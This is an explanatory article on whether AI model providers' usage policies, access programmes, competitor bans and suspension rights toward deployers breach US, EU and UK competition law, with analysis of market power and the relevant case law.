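# Do AI Providers' Safety Restrictions on Deployers Break Competition Law?

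## What model providers restrict and how competition law sorts it

Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic develop large general-purpose AI models and sell other businesses access to them. Many of those customers build products or services on the models, such as coding assistants, legal research services and tools that read insurance claims. The company that develops and supplies a model is its provider, and a business that builds on it is a deployer.

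Providers attach conditions to model access: they forbid some uses, require human supervision of others, reserve certain models for vetted customers, and retain the right to cut a customer off. The acceptable-use policy is the part of a provider's terms that lists forbidden or conditional uses. Safety is the usual reason for these conditions, and for many of them there is little reason to suspect another. But some also determine which businesses can compete with each other. OpenAI and Anthropic have a stake in that because they sell finished products as well as models.

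Competition law (antitrust law in the US) limits what firms may do to weaken competition, whether they act together or one powerful firm acts alone. Neither US nor EU law has a separate category for safety restrictions, so lawyers have to fit them into categories that courts developed for cartels, dealerships and patent licences. Which category fits depends on where in the supply chain the restriction applies and what form it takes.

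### From provider to end user

Suppose a software firm sells insurers a claims-handling tool that runs on Claude, Anthropic's family of models. The firm gets Claude through Amazon Bedrock, the service on which Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers models from many developers. The supply chain then has four parties: Anthropic, AWS, the software firm, and the insurer's claims handler, who uses the tool.

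The software firm uses Claude through AWS, but its contract for the model is with Anthropic. AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* lists Anthropic as the seller of the Claude models, on Anthropic's commercial terms, whereas AWS sells Alibaba's Qwen models there itself. The firm accepts Anthropic's terms when it first calls the model, according to AWS's *Request access to models*. Those terms incorporate Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which applies to customers who come through cloud providers and to the end users of products built on Claude. The policy therefore covers the conduct of the claims handler, who may never have heard of Anthropic.

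Account approval on Bedrock is light. A first-time Claude customer submits a form with the company's name, website, industry and intended use, and gets access immediately. One of Bedrock's technical entry points does not require the form. OpenAI has become stricter about intermediaries. Since 20 November 2026, its *Usage policies* (2026) have required prior approval for any platform that gives third parties direct access to its models. Ordinary applications that run on an OpenAI model do not need this approval.

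Filters then act on individual requests. Anthropic runs real-time safeguards that can block an output, and notes that a block does not by itself mean the user broke a rule. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS may also check automatically for breaches of its own policies and the model providers' policies, and for most OpenAI models it keeps flagged traffic for up to 30 days. AWS also discloses that some providers make human review by Amazon a condition of access to their models.

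Anthropic went further in June 2026 with Claude Fable 5. InfoQ (2026) reported that customers using the model on Bedrock had to give Anthropic access to their inputs and outputs, with human review of flagged content. Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher, objected that Bedrock had been valuable as "the neutral place between companies and model providers". AWS has since marked that data-sharing mode as legacy. The dispute was mostly about privacy and compliance, but it also bears on competition, because a provider that can see what deployers ask of its model may learn a good deal about their products, even if it keeps its contractual promise not to train on the content.

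The last control is suspension. Anthropic may warn a customer, or slow, suspend or end its access. Twelve Labs, a developer of video models, reserves the right to require its reseller, AWS, to suspend a Bedrock customer. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement lets OpenAI ask a deployer to suspend an offending end user, and suspend the user directly if the deployer is slow to act.

### Five kinds of restriction

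Banned uses take up most of an acceptable-use policy. Many are already crimes, such as child sexual abuse material, malware and fraud, and banning them excludes no legitimate competitor from any market. Bans on lawful business need closer scrutiny under competition law. OpenAI excludes real-money gambling and political campaigning, while Anthropic excludes "erotic chats" and any use that makes or suggests decisions in criminal justice. OpenAI may grant exceptions to "specific partners" case by case, considering both the partner and the use, and Anthropic may tailor its restrictions in contracts with some government customers. Even a sensible exception of this kind can let a provider allow one deployer to do what it forbids a rival to do.

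Conditions on deployment permit a use but raise its cost. Anthropic lists insurance claims as a high-risk area, so in the example above, a qualified person with authority to change the result must review Claude's recommendation to refuse a claim before anyone acts on it. The firm must also tell the claimant that AI was involved, though it need not name Claude. A recommendation to pay the claim needs no such review where the law allows. OpenAI has a similar rule against automating high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review. OpenAI's *Service Terms* also include a financial condition, under which a customer that disabled or ignored the relevant safety features loses OpenAI's protection against copyright claims over outputs.

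An access restriction limits who may use a model or which version they may use. The clearest current example is Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for cybersecurity work. Its lower tier, Blue, reduces refusals by some general models for approved defensive work. The higher tier, Red, gives approved organisations access to specialised cyber models, though the newest, GPT-6 Cyber, requires a separate approval as well. OpenAI considers identity, risk, intended use and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", and buying the service does not guarantee access. Approved customers may use Daybreak internally but not in products for their own customers, for which OpenAI directs them to a separate partner programme. Anthropic runs verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences, and keeps a list of supported regions.

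Of the restrictions providers impose, bans on using a model to build competitors most obviously serve the provider's commercial interests. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* bar customers from using the service "to build a competing product or service", which includes training a rival model but is not limited to it. The clause appears under the heading "Trust and Safety; Restrictions", although headings have no legal weight under the same terms. Anthropic's usage policy separately forbids distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, without Anthropic's authorisation.

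OpenAI has expanded its restrictions on developing competing models. Its August 2023 business terms (OpenAI, 2023) contained a short ban on using outputs to develop such models, with an exception for models that mainly classify or organise data, and gave no reason for the ban. The November 2026 policy covers customers who write training tasks, score answers or filter data for a substitute model, even if somebody else trains it. OpenAI's stated safety rationale is that distillation can pass on a model's capabilities without its safeguards. That concern is real, but the ban does not quite match it. The ban covers a customer that trains a carefully safeguarded rival but not one that trains a capable model with no safeguards, provided that model is not meant as an alternative to OpenAI's. A court might attribute this mismatch to ordinary drafting or treat it as a hint about the clause's purpose.

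The fifth kind is discretion to suspend or cut off a customer. Anthropic may end its commercial terms for convenience on 30 days' notice. It may suspend service sooner if it reasonably believes that a customer is breaking its rules, that the service is under attack, or that supplying the customer would materially raise its costs, and it accepts no liability for the customer's losses from a suspension. The cost ground has no evident link to safety. OpenAI's 2025 services agreement was tighter. It allowed termination only for an uncured material breach or insolvency, and OpenAI promised to tailor emergency suspensions narrowly. Its current usage policy, however, lets OpenAI withhold access wherever it reasonably believes this is necessary to protect its service, its users "or anyone else", subject to appeal.

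### An early survey, and what has changed

*Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) is the fullest count of such rules and dates from spring 2024. Klyman collected the policies of 30 developers by searching their terms of service, then the licence for each developer's main model, then any binding documents these referred to. Klyman read the policies line by line, made a category for each distinct prohibited use, and reread them to mark which of the resulting 127 categories each policy contained. Anthropic's policy contained 69, OpenAI's and Cohere's contained 46 each, and the policy of the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi contained 6.

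These totals reflect drafting style as much as strictness. Klyman gave two policies the same code only where their wording was nearly identical, and all 30 had a general ban on illegal content that could cover the same uses as dozens of specific bans. The restrictions on competitors are easier to interpret. Six developers forbade customers to train other models on their outputs, 16 forbade building a competing service, and 8 had neither ban.

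Klyman also measured how often pairs of policies agreed, meaning that both listed a category or both left it out. Anthropic's policy agreed with those of the other developers on AWS in fewer than 60 per cent of categories. A cloud platform therefore had to enforce several different policies or apply the strictest rule in each category to every model. The second option would affect competition, because one provider's restriction would bind its rivals' customers. At the time, there was little evidence that platforms had built tools to enforce the developers' policies.

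Enforcement was generally opaque. In a post of the same title, Klyman cited a 2023 transparency index which found that only 3 of 10 leading developers disclosed how they enforced their policies, and only 2 gave users any justification when they enforced them.

Several of these findings are out of date. In 2024 Anthropic was among nine developers that banned political content such as campaigning and lobbying. Its policy now targets deception and voter suppression, while OpenAI still bans campaigning outright. Neither company explicitly banned promoting eating disorders in 2024, but both do now. AWS does look for breaches of the providers' policies. The conditions on deployment have also changed. In August 2025 Anthropic limited its high-risk requirements to outputs that reach consumers and excluded dealings between businesses. Under the current text, which the tracking site ConductAtlas dates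 to 12 November 2026, the requirements apply when the model's recommendation concerns an individual, so they cover an employer's internal screening of job applicants.

OpenAI once reviewed customers' applications before launch. In November 2022 it stopped requiring developers even to register them, but it now requires prior approval again for intermediaries and for national security and law enforcement work. Both companies state the penalties they may impose, and OpenAI offers an appeal, but neither policy sets out which breach leads to which penalty. A deployer that suspects unequal treatment still has little to compare its case with.

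### Agreement or single firm, rival or customer

Which law applies to a restriction depends on whether it comes from an agreement or a single firm's decision, and on whether the parties compete with each other or are supplier and customer.

| | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreements between firms | Sherman Act, section 1 | Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU | Competition Act 1998, Chapter I |
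| Conduct of one powerful firm | Sherman Act, section 2 | Article 102 of the same treaty | Competition Act 1998, Chapter II |
| Main public enforcers | Justice Department, Federal Trade Commission, state attorneys general | European Commission, national authorities | Competition and Markets Authority |

A clause in a contract is an agreement even if the customer had no chance to negotiate it. A US appeals court confirmed this in 2023 in *Epic Games v. Apple*, which concerned Apple's standard terms for app developers. Banned uses, deployment conditions and bans on building competitors therefore usually fall under section 1 or Article 101. A filter, a refused application or a decision to stop supplying is more often the act of one firm. US law leaves such a firm largely free to choose its customers unless it has monopoly power or is dangerously close to getting it. EU and UK law likewise reserve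 the stricter duties for dominant firms. A contract term that a monopolist uses to keep rivals out can also break section 2 or Article 102.

Firms in an industry can use similar clauses without having agreed to do so. Of the 30 developers Klyman studied, 22 restricted either distillation or competing services, and any of them had reason to do this without consulting the others. A plaintiff who alleged a common plan would need evidence of contact between the firms, or of behaviour that made sense for one firm only if the others did the same. The policies differ widely, which is evidence against a common plan.

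Competition law distinguishes between agreements among competitors, called horizontal agreements, and terms a supplier sets for its customers, called vertical restraints, because competitors who agree to limit competition are far more dangerous to customers. In AI, two firms are often both supplier and customer and competitors. Anthropic supplies developers of coding tools and sells its own coding tool, Claude Code. AWS resells Anthropic's models alongside Amazon's own. US courts generally treat a restriction as vertical when a firm imposes it as a supplier, even if the firm also competes with the customer. EU rules start with the same approach but are stricter about the information that passes between such firms.

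### How courts weigh a restriction

American courts condemn a few kinds of horizontal agreements under the per se rule, without weighing their effects or the reasons for them. Price fixing and market division are the standard cases, and some joint boycotts also qualify. Courts judge nearly all other restraints, including almost all vertical ones, under the rule of reason, in which the burden of proof shifts between the plaintiff and the defendant.

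Suppose a deployer wants to build a rival coding agent on Claude and challenges the ban on competing products. It must first prove substantial harm to competition in a defined market, and most plaintiffs fail at this step. It can prove harm directly, with evidence of higher prices or lower output, or indirectly, by showing that Anthropic has market power and that the clause tends to keep rivals out. Market power is the ability to raise prices or worsen terms without losing so much business that the change is unprofitable. If the deployer succeeds, Anthropic must point to a competitive benefit of the ban. It might argue that firms would invest less in models if customers could freely use them to produce copies. The deployer can respond that a less restrictive rule, such as a ban on distillation alone, would protect that investment about as well. Some courts then weigh the remaining harm and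 benefit.

To prove monopolisation under Section 2, a plaintiff must show that the defendant has monopoly power in a market and gained or kept it by excluding rivals rather than by offering a better product. Attempted monopolisation requires anticompetitive conduct, a specific intent to monopolise and a dangerous probability of success.

The closest EU equivalent to the per se rule is restriction by object, a category for agreements so likely to harm competition that the authority need not prove effects. It is slightly less strict, because even these agreements can in principle be exempted under Article 101(3) if the parties prove that the agreement brings efficiencies, that consumers get a fair share of them, that the restriction is indispensable, and that competition remains in a substantial part of the market. For other agreements, the authority or claimant must first show actual or likely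 harm to competition. Under Article 102, the authority or claimant must prove dominance and abuse, and the firm may offer an objective justification by showing that its conduct was necessary and proportionate to a legitimate aim. UK law has the same structure, though since Brexit British courts and the Competition and Markets Authority have had some freedom to depart from earlier EU rulings.

### Who can sue, and for what

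The US Justice Department can bring civil and criminal cases. It brings criminal cases chiefly against hard-core cartels, and individuals may go to prison. The Federal Trade Commission can order a firm to stop anticompetitive conduct, and state attorneys general can sue on behalf of residents. Private plaintiffs can seek an injunction or three times their losses plus legal costs, provided the loss flows from harm to competition. A deployer that merely dislikes a rule does not meet this requirement, known as antitrust injury.

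Buying through a cloud platform can make it harder for a deployer to recover damages from the model's provider. Under the Supreme Court's 1977 *Illinois Brick* decision, a customer generally cannot recover federal damages for an overcharge passed on by an intermediary. Because AWS names Anthropic as the seller of Claude on Bedrock, a deployer there has a decent argument that it bought directly from Anthropic. AWS itself sells Alibaba's Qwen, so a deployer of that model would have a much weaker argument that it bought directly from Alibaba.

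The providers' contracts also steer disputes away from court. Anthropic requires arbitration in San Francisco for most customers and in Dublin for those in Europe and the UK. It bars class actions as far as the law allows and generally caps its liability at a year's fees. OpenAI's 2025 agreement also requires arbitration. Such a cap may not hold against a statutory antitrust claim, and public enforcers are not parties to the contract, but a small deployer will have to consider the cost of arbitration before the legal merits of its claim.

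The European Commission can fine a firm up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover and order it to change its conduct, and the UK authority has similar powers. Injured firms and indirect purchasers can claim compensation in national courts, but damages are not trebled. An agreement that breaches Article 101 is also void, so a deployer sued by a provider for breach of contract can use the article as a defence.

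### The order of questions

Anyone judging a restriction can save effort by asking:

1. What does the restriction stop, at which link in the chain, and who decided on it?
2. Does it rest on an agreement or on one firm's decision, and are the parties rivals or supplier and customer?
3. In which market, if any, does the provider have market power?
4. Does the restriction harm competition there, for example through foreclosure, which means shutting rivals out of customers or inputs they need in order to compete?
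5. Is safety the real reason or a pretext, does the restriction serve it, and would a less restrictive alternative do as well?

If rivals agree on a restriction, a court may apply the per se rule or find a restriction by object, and then it need not go through the third and fourth questions in full. EU law also treats a few vertical terms this way, such as a fixed resale price. For most of what providers impose on deployers, though, the third question is decisive, because a provider without market power can usually impose a foolish or even insincere rule on its customers without breaking competition law. The provider's sincerity, part of the fifth question, therefore usually matters only if it has market power.

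## Whether the provider has market power

Suppose a provider with a tenth of the market forbids deployers to use its model for tax advice. Tax-software firms will buy another model, the provider will lose their business, and people who need help with a tax return will hardly notice. If a provider with nearly the whole market imposed the same ban for the same safety reasons, it could put those firms out of business or move their customers to its own tax product. Most challenges to a single provider's restriction therefore depend on whether deployers can switch to another provider, and most fail because deployers can.

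Lawyers usually begin with market share. The share that matters depends on the claim.

| Legal question | Working threshold |
|---|---|
| EU and UK exemption for vertical agreements | Supplier and buyer each at or below 30 per cent |
| EU and UK dominance | Rare below 40 per cent, presumed from 50 |
| US section 1 claim against a vertical restraint | No fixed figure, but a share below 30 per cent is rarely enough |
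| US attempted monopolisation | Around half |
| US monopoly power | Usually about two-thirds or more |

Since its 1991 *AKZO* judgment, the EU Court of Justice has presumed that a firm with a market share of at least 50 per cent is dominant, though the firm can rebut the presumption. Findings of dominance below 40 per cent are very rare, and lawyers still cite the Commission's 1999 decision against British Airways, whose share was just under that. American courts require a higher share. In the 1945 *Alcoa* case, Judge Learned Hand thought 90 per cent enough for a monopoly, 60 or 64 per cent doubtful and 33 per cent certainly too little, and later courts have mostly followed that scale.

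The 30 per cent ceiling is a safe harbour. If provider and deployer are both below it, EU law automatically exempts most of the terms between them, provided the contract meets certain conditions on its content. Exceeding the ceiling is not itself illegal, but the provider then has to be ready to defend each term individually.

Even a very high market share does not prove market power. In 2013 the EU's General Court upheld the Commission's clearance of Microsoft's purchase of Skype, although the two firms together had 80 to 90 per cent of one segment of consumer video calling. The court reasoned that large shares may not last in a young sector with short innovation cycles. That was a merger case, but any AI provider accused of dominance would cite it.

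### Drawing the market

Calculating a provider's market share requires first deciding which products are in the market. A challenger will argue for a narrow market and the provider for a wide one. For AI models, at least four definitions are plausible.

The widest possible market includes all general-purpose models, even small and free ones. This definition is realistic for a deployer that sorts customer emails, because dozens of models can do the job. A firm that sells an agent for long engineering projects may regard only the few most capable models, the frontier models, as usable. A still narrower market includes only models that are good at one task, such as coding. Anthropic and OpenAI sell coding tools to programmers and also sell model access to other firms that make coding tools. These two levels of supply are easy to confuse, but a provider could have much more market power at one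 than at the other.

The narrowest candidate market is access to models through one cloud. A deployer whose data, security approvals and spending commitments are all with AWS may see Bedrock as its only practical source of models. But Anthropic's usage policy applies to Claude across clouds, so switching clouds would not free the deployer from it. A single-cloud market is therefore more useful for challenging AWS's conduct than Anthropic's.

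### The hypothetical-monopolist test

To choose between candidate markets, economists imagine that one firm controls every product in one of them and ask whether it could profitably raise the price by a small but lasting amount, usually 5 per cent. If too many customers would leave, the market is too narrow, so the economists add the products those customers would turn to and run the test again.

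How many is too many depends on the profit margin. Say the imaginary monopolist of frontier models sells 1,000 units at $100 each, and each unit costs $40 to supply. Its margin is 60 per cent and it makes $60,000. After a 5 per cent rise it makes $65 on each unit, so it needs to sell about 923 units to make $60,000 again. It can afford to lose 77 of the 1,000, or 7.7 per cent. In general, with price rise t and margin m, both as fractions of the original price, the break-even or critical loss is

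critical loss = t / (t + m)

which here is 0.05 / 0.65. If deployers would move more than 7.7 per cent of their purchases to cheaper or open models, the rise fails and those models belong in the market. At a margin of 30 per cent the monopolist could afford to lose 14.3 per cent, and at 80 per cent only 5.9. The margin should include only costs that vary with sales, such as the computing power that answers requests. The cost of training the model stays out, which is one reason margins in this business can be high on paper while the company loses money.

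This arithmetic seems to favour providers, because high margins produce a low critical loss and so suggest wide markets. But high margins are also often a sign that customers do not leave easily. If a single provider has set its price to maximise profit, a margin of 60 per cent implies that it would lose about 8.3 per cent of its sales after a 5 per cent price rise (0.05 / 0.60). Some of those sales would go to other frontier models, which the imaginary monopolist also owns. If more than one in 13 did, the monopolist's loss would fall below the critical loss of 7.7 per cent. Deployers who leave Claude surely choose a GPT model more often than that, so on these assumptions frontier models would be a market of their own. The weak assumption is that providers set prices to maximise current profit. A provider that keeps prices low to win customers does not, and a court would want evidence of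 actual switching.

### When quality matters more than price

The price of a token, the unit of text by which providers charge, is a poor guide to what deployers pay for a result, because an agent may take many steps and fail at the end. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) observes that the per-token price "says almost nothing about what a task costs". Suppose one model costs $1 an attempt and succeeds half the time, while another costs $1.80 and succeeds 95 per cent of the time. A finished task costs $2 on average with the first and $1.89 with the second. If the second provider raises its price by 5 per cent, a finished task still costs only $1.99, so its customers stay, even though the first provider charges little more than half as much per attempt.

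A safety restriction changes the quality of the service, so it is more useful to ask whether deployers would leave if the terms got worse than if the price rose. The US agencies' 2023 merger guidelines allow for a "worsening of terms" in place of a price rise, and the European Commission's 2024 notice on market definition also accepts tests based on quality. Neither gives an equivalent of the 5 per cent threshold used for price, so it is unclear whether a filter that wrongly refuses one more request in fifty is a small change or a large one. The best evidence is probably what deployers did after a provider last tightened its rules.

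Falling prices complicate the test further, because there is no stable price to start from. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks and found that it fell about 47 per cent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. At that rate, a provider that started at the lowest price and kept it unchanged for three months would end up 89 per cent more expensive than the cheapest equivalent. An economist who looked only for price increases would miss this relative increase.

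When a firm may already be a monopolist, evidence that buyers would switch to other products at the current price can mislead. A monopolist raises its price until buyers are about to switch, so switching at that price can be a symptom of monopoly. The US Supreme Court relied on this kind of evidence in 1956, when it decided that du Pont had no monopoly of cellophane because buyers would readily switch to other wrappings.

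### Shares in late 2026

Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), an annual survey, found that Anthropic had 55 per cent of businesses' spending on direct model access, up from 40 per cent a year earlier. OpenAI had 31 per cent, and Google had 9 per cent, down from 21. If this is the right market, Anthropic is above the EU's 50 per cent threshold but below the level at which American courts usually find a monopoly. Excluding every provider except these three raises Anthropic's share only to 58 per cent.

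Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, and its survey sample was small. SaaStr's *AI Spend Hit $177 Billion This Year* (2026) reports that the sample was about 400 US decision-makers who spent some $4 billion on AI between them, compared with Menlo's estimate of $177 billion for all business deployment. The survey is weak evidence about Europe, where a Commission case would need its own figures. An earlier survey by the venture firm a16z, an investor in OpenAI, had a very different result. a16z's *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race* gives OpenAI about 56 per cent of companies' spending. The surveys were done at different times and counted different products, which explains some of the difference. Still, each firm found that the company it had invested in was ahead, and a court would want sales records.

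Payment data are less open to that objection. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) uses data from Ramp, which handles card and invoice payments for American businesses. It reports that 44.8 per cent of Ramp's customers paid Anthropic in October 2026 and 40.6 per cent paid OpenAI. Since only 56.8 per cent paid for any AI, at least 28.6 per cent must have paid both companies, which is half of all the paying businesses. An earlier post by Kharazian, *Anthropic's breakout month*, had put the overlap at 16 per cent, up from 8 per cent the year before. A customer that already has accounts with two suppliers can move work between them fairly easily. However, these figures count firms rather than dollars, and 1 per cent of businesses provide 80 per cent of the two companies' revenue from Ramp's customers.

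Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had 19 per cent of business usage in Menlo's survey but 4 per cent of spending. According to 岳 (2026), in *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍！*, the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily gave the average prices behind this gap as $0.13 per million tokens for open models and about $0.70 for closed ones. Businesses that pay five times as much for closed models evidently think they are getting something different, which supports treating frontier models as a separate market. But the test depends on the least committed 8 per cent or so of purchases, and an average price cannot show what the buyers making them would do.

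The leading providers also have a strong position downstream in coding. Two companies took 70 per cent of the $34 billion that businesses spent on AI coding products, according to *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year* (Rojas, 2026). But Menlo estimates that spending on coding products from independent toolmakers outside the labs nearly tripled to $10 billion in a year. Deployers among these toolmakers have the most to fear from a ban on competing products, and their growth is also the provider's best evidence that its ban has done no harm so far.

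### Whether the lead can last

Competition law is mainly concerned with market power that lasts. Menlo Ventures (2025) estimated that OpenAI's share of business usage fell from half at the end of 2023 to a quarter by mid-2025, so a dominance case based on the 2023 share would have failed.

Switching seems easy for many buyers. Kharazian's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* compares OpenAI's Codex with Anthropic's coding product and calls the cost of switching between the models "minimal". New suppliers can also grow quickly. The share of Ramp's customers that paid SpaceXAI rose by 2.2 percentage points in October, to 6.3 per cent. The average price per million tokens fell 21 per cent in a month, and although part of that fall may come from businesses choosing cheaper models, that is also a form of competition.

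Open-weight models also appeal to a deployer that wants to escape a provider's rules because it can run them on its own machines, where the provider of a closed model cannot cut it off. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) measures their lag by finding the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score. On 3 December 2026 the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The lag had been 64 days when Moonshot released the weights a month earlier, and it grows until the next open release. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the lag at about four months in September. Open models are further behind in hacking ability.

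Three months is a short wait by the standards of competition law, under which entry within two years has often counted as quick enough to restrain an incumbent. A company whose coding agent competes with Claude Code may still lose its customers in that time, though a maker of tax software can manage with an older model. Some businesses cannot use Chinese models for security or contractual reasons. Their wait is nearly twice as long, because the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind by Raschka's measure.

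It is less certain how much the open models restrain the leading providers in practice. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judged two of them, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, capable of many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's growth. Yet Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs*, from the same summer, found no visible loss of business customers at OpenAI or Anthropic, and none of the broad price cuts that a serious loss would provoke. Epoch AI's results suggest that a provider may have real market power with its newest model but very little with last year's. The cost of a new level of performance falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, by about 66 per cent a quarter, perhaps because the first company to get there can briefly charge a premium.

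The case that providers have lasting market power rests on how hard it is to reach the frontier. Stucke and Ezrachi, in *Antitrust & AI supply chains*, described a supply chain in which Nvidia supplied most of the processors and Amazon, Microsoft and Google controlled the leading clouds. They feared that firms with power in one layer would extend it to others, as data and scale reinforced each other. Barnett (2026) responded to such concerns in *A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem*, pointing out that developers typically deal with several cloud companies on non-exclusive terms, and that money from those companies had helped independent developers enter the market. Barnett is persuasive about OpenAI and Anthropic, which would hardly exist without that money. It is less clear that the next entrant could raise as much, now that the cloud companies have chosen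 their partners.

The leaders' research may also be speeding up. METR, a non-profit evaluator, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as in the period up to October 2025, mainly because AI was helping with the research. If rivals do not speed up equally, a three-month lag will mean a larger gap in ability each year, and past changes in who leads will be a worse guide to future ones.

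On present evidence, the most plausible case of dominance is Anthropic's sale of model access to businesses in the EU, provided European figures resemble Menlo's and hold for a few years. OpenAI's position in that market is weaker. A plaintiff bringing a US monopolisation claim against either company would have to define a narrower market, probably limited to the newest models or to coding, and explain convincingly why half of paying businesses use both.

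### What the authorities have concluded

The main public inquiries have warned about AI markets, but none has decided that OpenAI or Anthropic is dominant in models, so deployers have no such finding to rely on. The most recent step came in October 2026, when the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) proposed giving Microsoft strategic market status in business software (*Proposed decision*, 2026). The CMA has since concluded its consultation. The status requires substantial and entrenched market power in a digital activity, and it allows the CMA to set rules for a firm without first proving abuse. The CMA could eventually give a model provider this status, but this proposal concerned Microsoft's software.

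The European Commission opened two AI investigations in December 2025, according to a January 2026 review by the law firm WSGR. One concerns WhatsApp terms that allegedly shut out rival chatbots, and the other concerns Google's use of publishers' and YouTube creators' content for its AI. In both, the suspected market power is in an older business such as messaging or search. Commissioner Teresa Ribera said that many of the risks in the Commission's 2024 policy brief on generative AI were "now beginning to materialize".

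American conclusions point the other way. In September 2025 the court that had found Google to be a search monopolist treated generative AI as a source of new competition, and partly for that reason refused the government's harsher remedies. In January 2025 the Federal Trade Commission published a study of the cloud companies' partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic. Andrew Ferguson, who later became its chair, dissented from the section on possible harms and warned against "broad conclusions about the AI industry". WSGR expected close scrutiny but narrow enforcement, aimed mostly at the largest established technology companies. Britain's CMA had been more worried in April 2024, when it described a web of more than 90 partnerships and investments involving the same few large firms.

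### Lock-in after purchase

A deployer that cannot show that its provider has power over the whole market may argue that it could choose between providers before it bought but is now locked in. The leading American case is the Supreme Court's 1992 decision in *Eastman Kodak v. Image Technical Services*. Kodak competed with other makers to sell photocopiers, and also sold parts and repairs. When independent repair firms undercut it, Kodak restricted their supply of parts. It argued that it could not exploit owners of its machines, because new buyers would then choose another make. The Court refused to end the case on that theory alone. Replacing a machine was expensive, and many owners could not have worked out the lifetime cost of repairs when they bought. Parts and service for one brand could therefore be a market in themselves.

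Later courts have applied the idea narrowly. Under *Epic v. Apple* (2023), a plaintiff must show that customers did not generally know of the restriction when they bought, that they could not easily estimate its cost in advance, and that switching is expensive. The plaintiff must also show that ordinary evidence about substitutes does not contradict so narrow a market. The European Commission takes a similar approach, considering whether buyers can compare lifetime costs and whether enough of them would buy elsewhere if the later terms got worse.

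The firm that sells a claims-handling tool to insurers spends $500,000 a year on Claude. Switching would cost it $200,000, which covers tuning another model, retesting the prompts and getting its customers' approval again. A 5 per cent price rise costs it $25,000 a year, so switching would take eight years to pay for itself. The firm will stay, and the provider could worsen its terms by nearly $200,000 in total before leaving made sense. But providers retire models often, and the firm has to repeat much of that testing with each new version, so the lock-in may last only until the next one.

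The strongest *Kodak* claim would come from a deployer that paid to tune a model on the provider's servers, could not take the tuned version elsewhere, and then faced a restriction it had no reason to expect. OpenAI's broader ban on helping to develop competing models, which took effect in November 2026, might qualify for some customers who had built under the earlier, shorter version. A firm that built a rival coding agent on Claude has a much weaker claim, since Anthropic's terms already prohibited competing products and allowed termination on 30 days' notice. Such a firm may have a better claim under German law, which protects businesses that depend on a supplier and have no adequate alternative, even where the supplier is not dominant.

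## Terms written into the deployer's contract

Even a provider with market power can lawfully impose most of its contract terms. A term breaks competition law only if it weakens competition, and many terms cost a deployer money or close off a line of business without weakening competition. US and EU law apply different rules, but both allow most vertical restraints that leave the customer free to set its own prices.

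### The American route

The leading American case is *Continental T. V., Inc. v. GTE Sylvania Inc.* (1977). In the early 1960s Sylvania had 1 or 2 per cent of US television sales. It cut the number of its dealers and let each sell only from approved locations, hoping that dealers who competed less with each other would sell harder against other brands. Continental, a San Francisco dealer, moved sets to an unapproved shop in Sacramento, lost its franchise and argued that the location restriction was illegal per se. The 1967 *Schwinn* decision supported this argument, but the US Supreme Court overruled *Schwinn* and held that the restriction should be judged under the rule of reason.

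The Court cared more about competition between brands than about competition among dealers in one brand. A dealer has little reason to pay for demonstrations if customers can watch them and then buy the same set for less from another dealer nearby, so a location rule can make the whole brand a stronger competitor. Market share also mattered. The Supreme Court noted that the appeals court had compared Sylvania's share with Schwinn's before concluding that Sylvania's rule was less likely to do harm. In *Business Electronics v. Sharp* (1988), the Supreme Court required a "demonstrable economic effect" before condemning any other type of vertical restraint outright.

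*Ohio v. American Express* (2018) made these cases harder to win. American Express, with about 26 per cent of US credit-card spending, forbade shops to steer customers towards cards that charged the shops lower fees. The plaintiffs proved that American Express had repeatedly raised its own fees to shops, but the Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that this was not enough. It reasoned that a card network serves both shoppers and shops, so the plaintiffs had to show harm across both groups. The Court also held that anyone challenging a vertical restraint must define a market, since such a restraint often poses no risk unless the firm imposing it has market power.

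A deployer would have to meet that market-definition requirement, but it could probably avoid the rule about counting both groups. The Court confined that rule to platforms that join two sides in a single transaction, such as a card payment. A provider selling model access to a tax-software firm is an ordinary supplier, though a provider that runs an app store inside its chatbot might not be.

Suppose OpenAI forbids deployers to use its models for weapons design. A defence contractor loses a useful tool and may make a worse product, but the ban doesn't harm OpenAI's rivals, and some of them gain the contractor's business. OpenAI does not make weapons, so it has nothing to gain from weaker contractors, and the ban applies equally to all of them. A court would probably reject a contractor's competition claim without asking whether the ban makes anyone safer. The claim would be stronger if OpenAI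 exempted one contractor in which it held shares, but even then the others would have to show that they could not get a comparable model elsewhere.

### The European route

Article 101 applies to agreements that appreciably restrict competition, by object or by effect. The EU's 2022 vertical block exemption regulation, which runs until May 2034, spares most supply contracts a full inquiry. If the provider and deployer each have a market share of no more than 30 per cent, the exemption covers their contract except for terms on two blacklists.

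If a contract contains any term on the first list, the hardcore restrictions, the entire contract loses the exemption. These terms include fixed or minimum resale prices, most limits on where or to whom a buyer may sell, and terms that stop a buyer from using the internet effectively to sell. A term on the other list loses the exemption only for itself. The most relevant terms on that list are those that ban a business from making or buying competing products for more than five years or indefinitely. The UK has a very similar exemption until June 2028, but its hardcore restrictions include some clauses that stop a business from offering consumers better terms through another sales channel.

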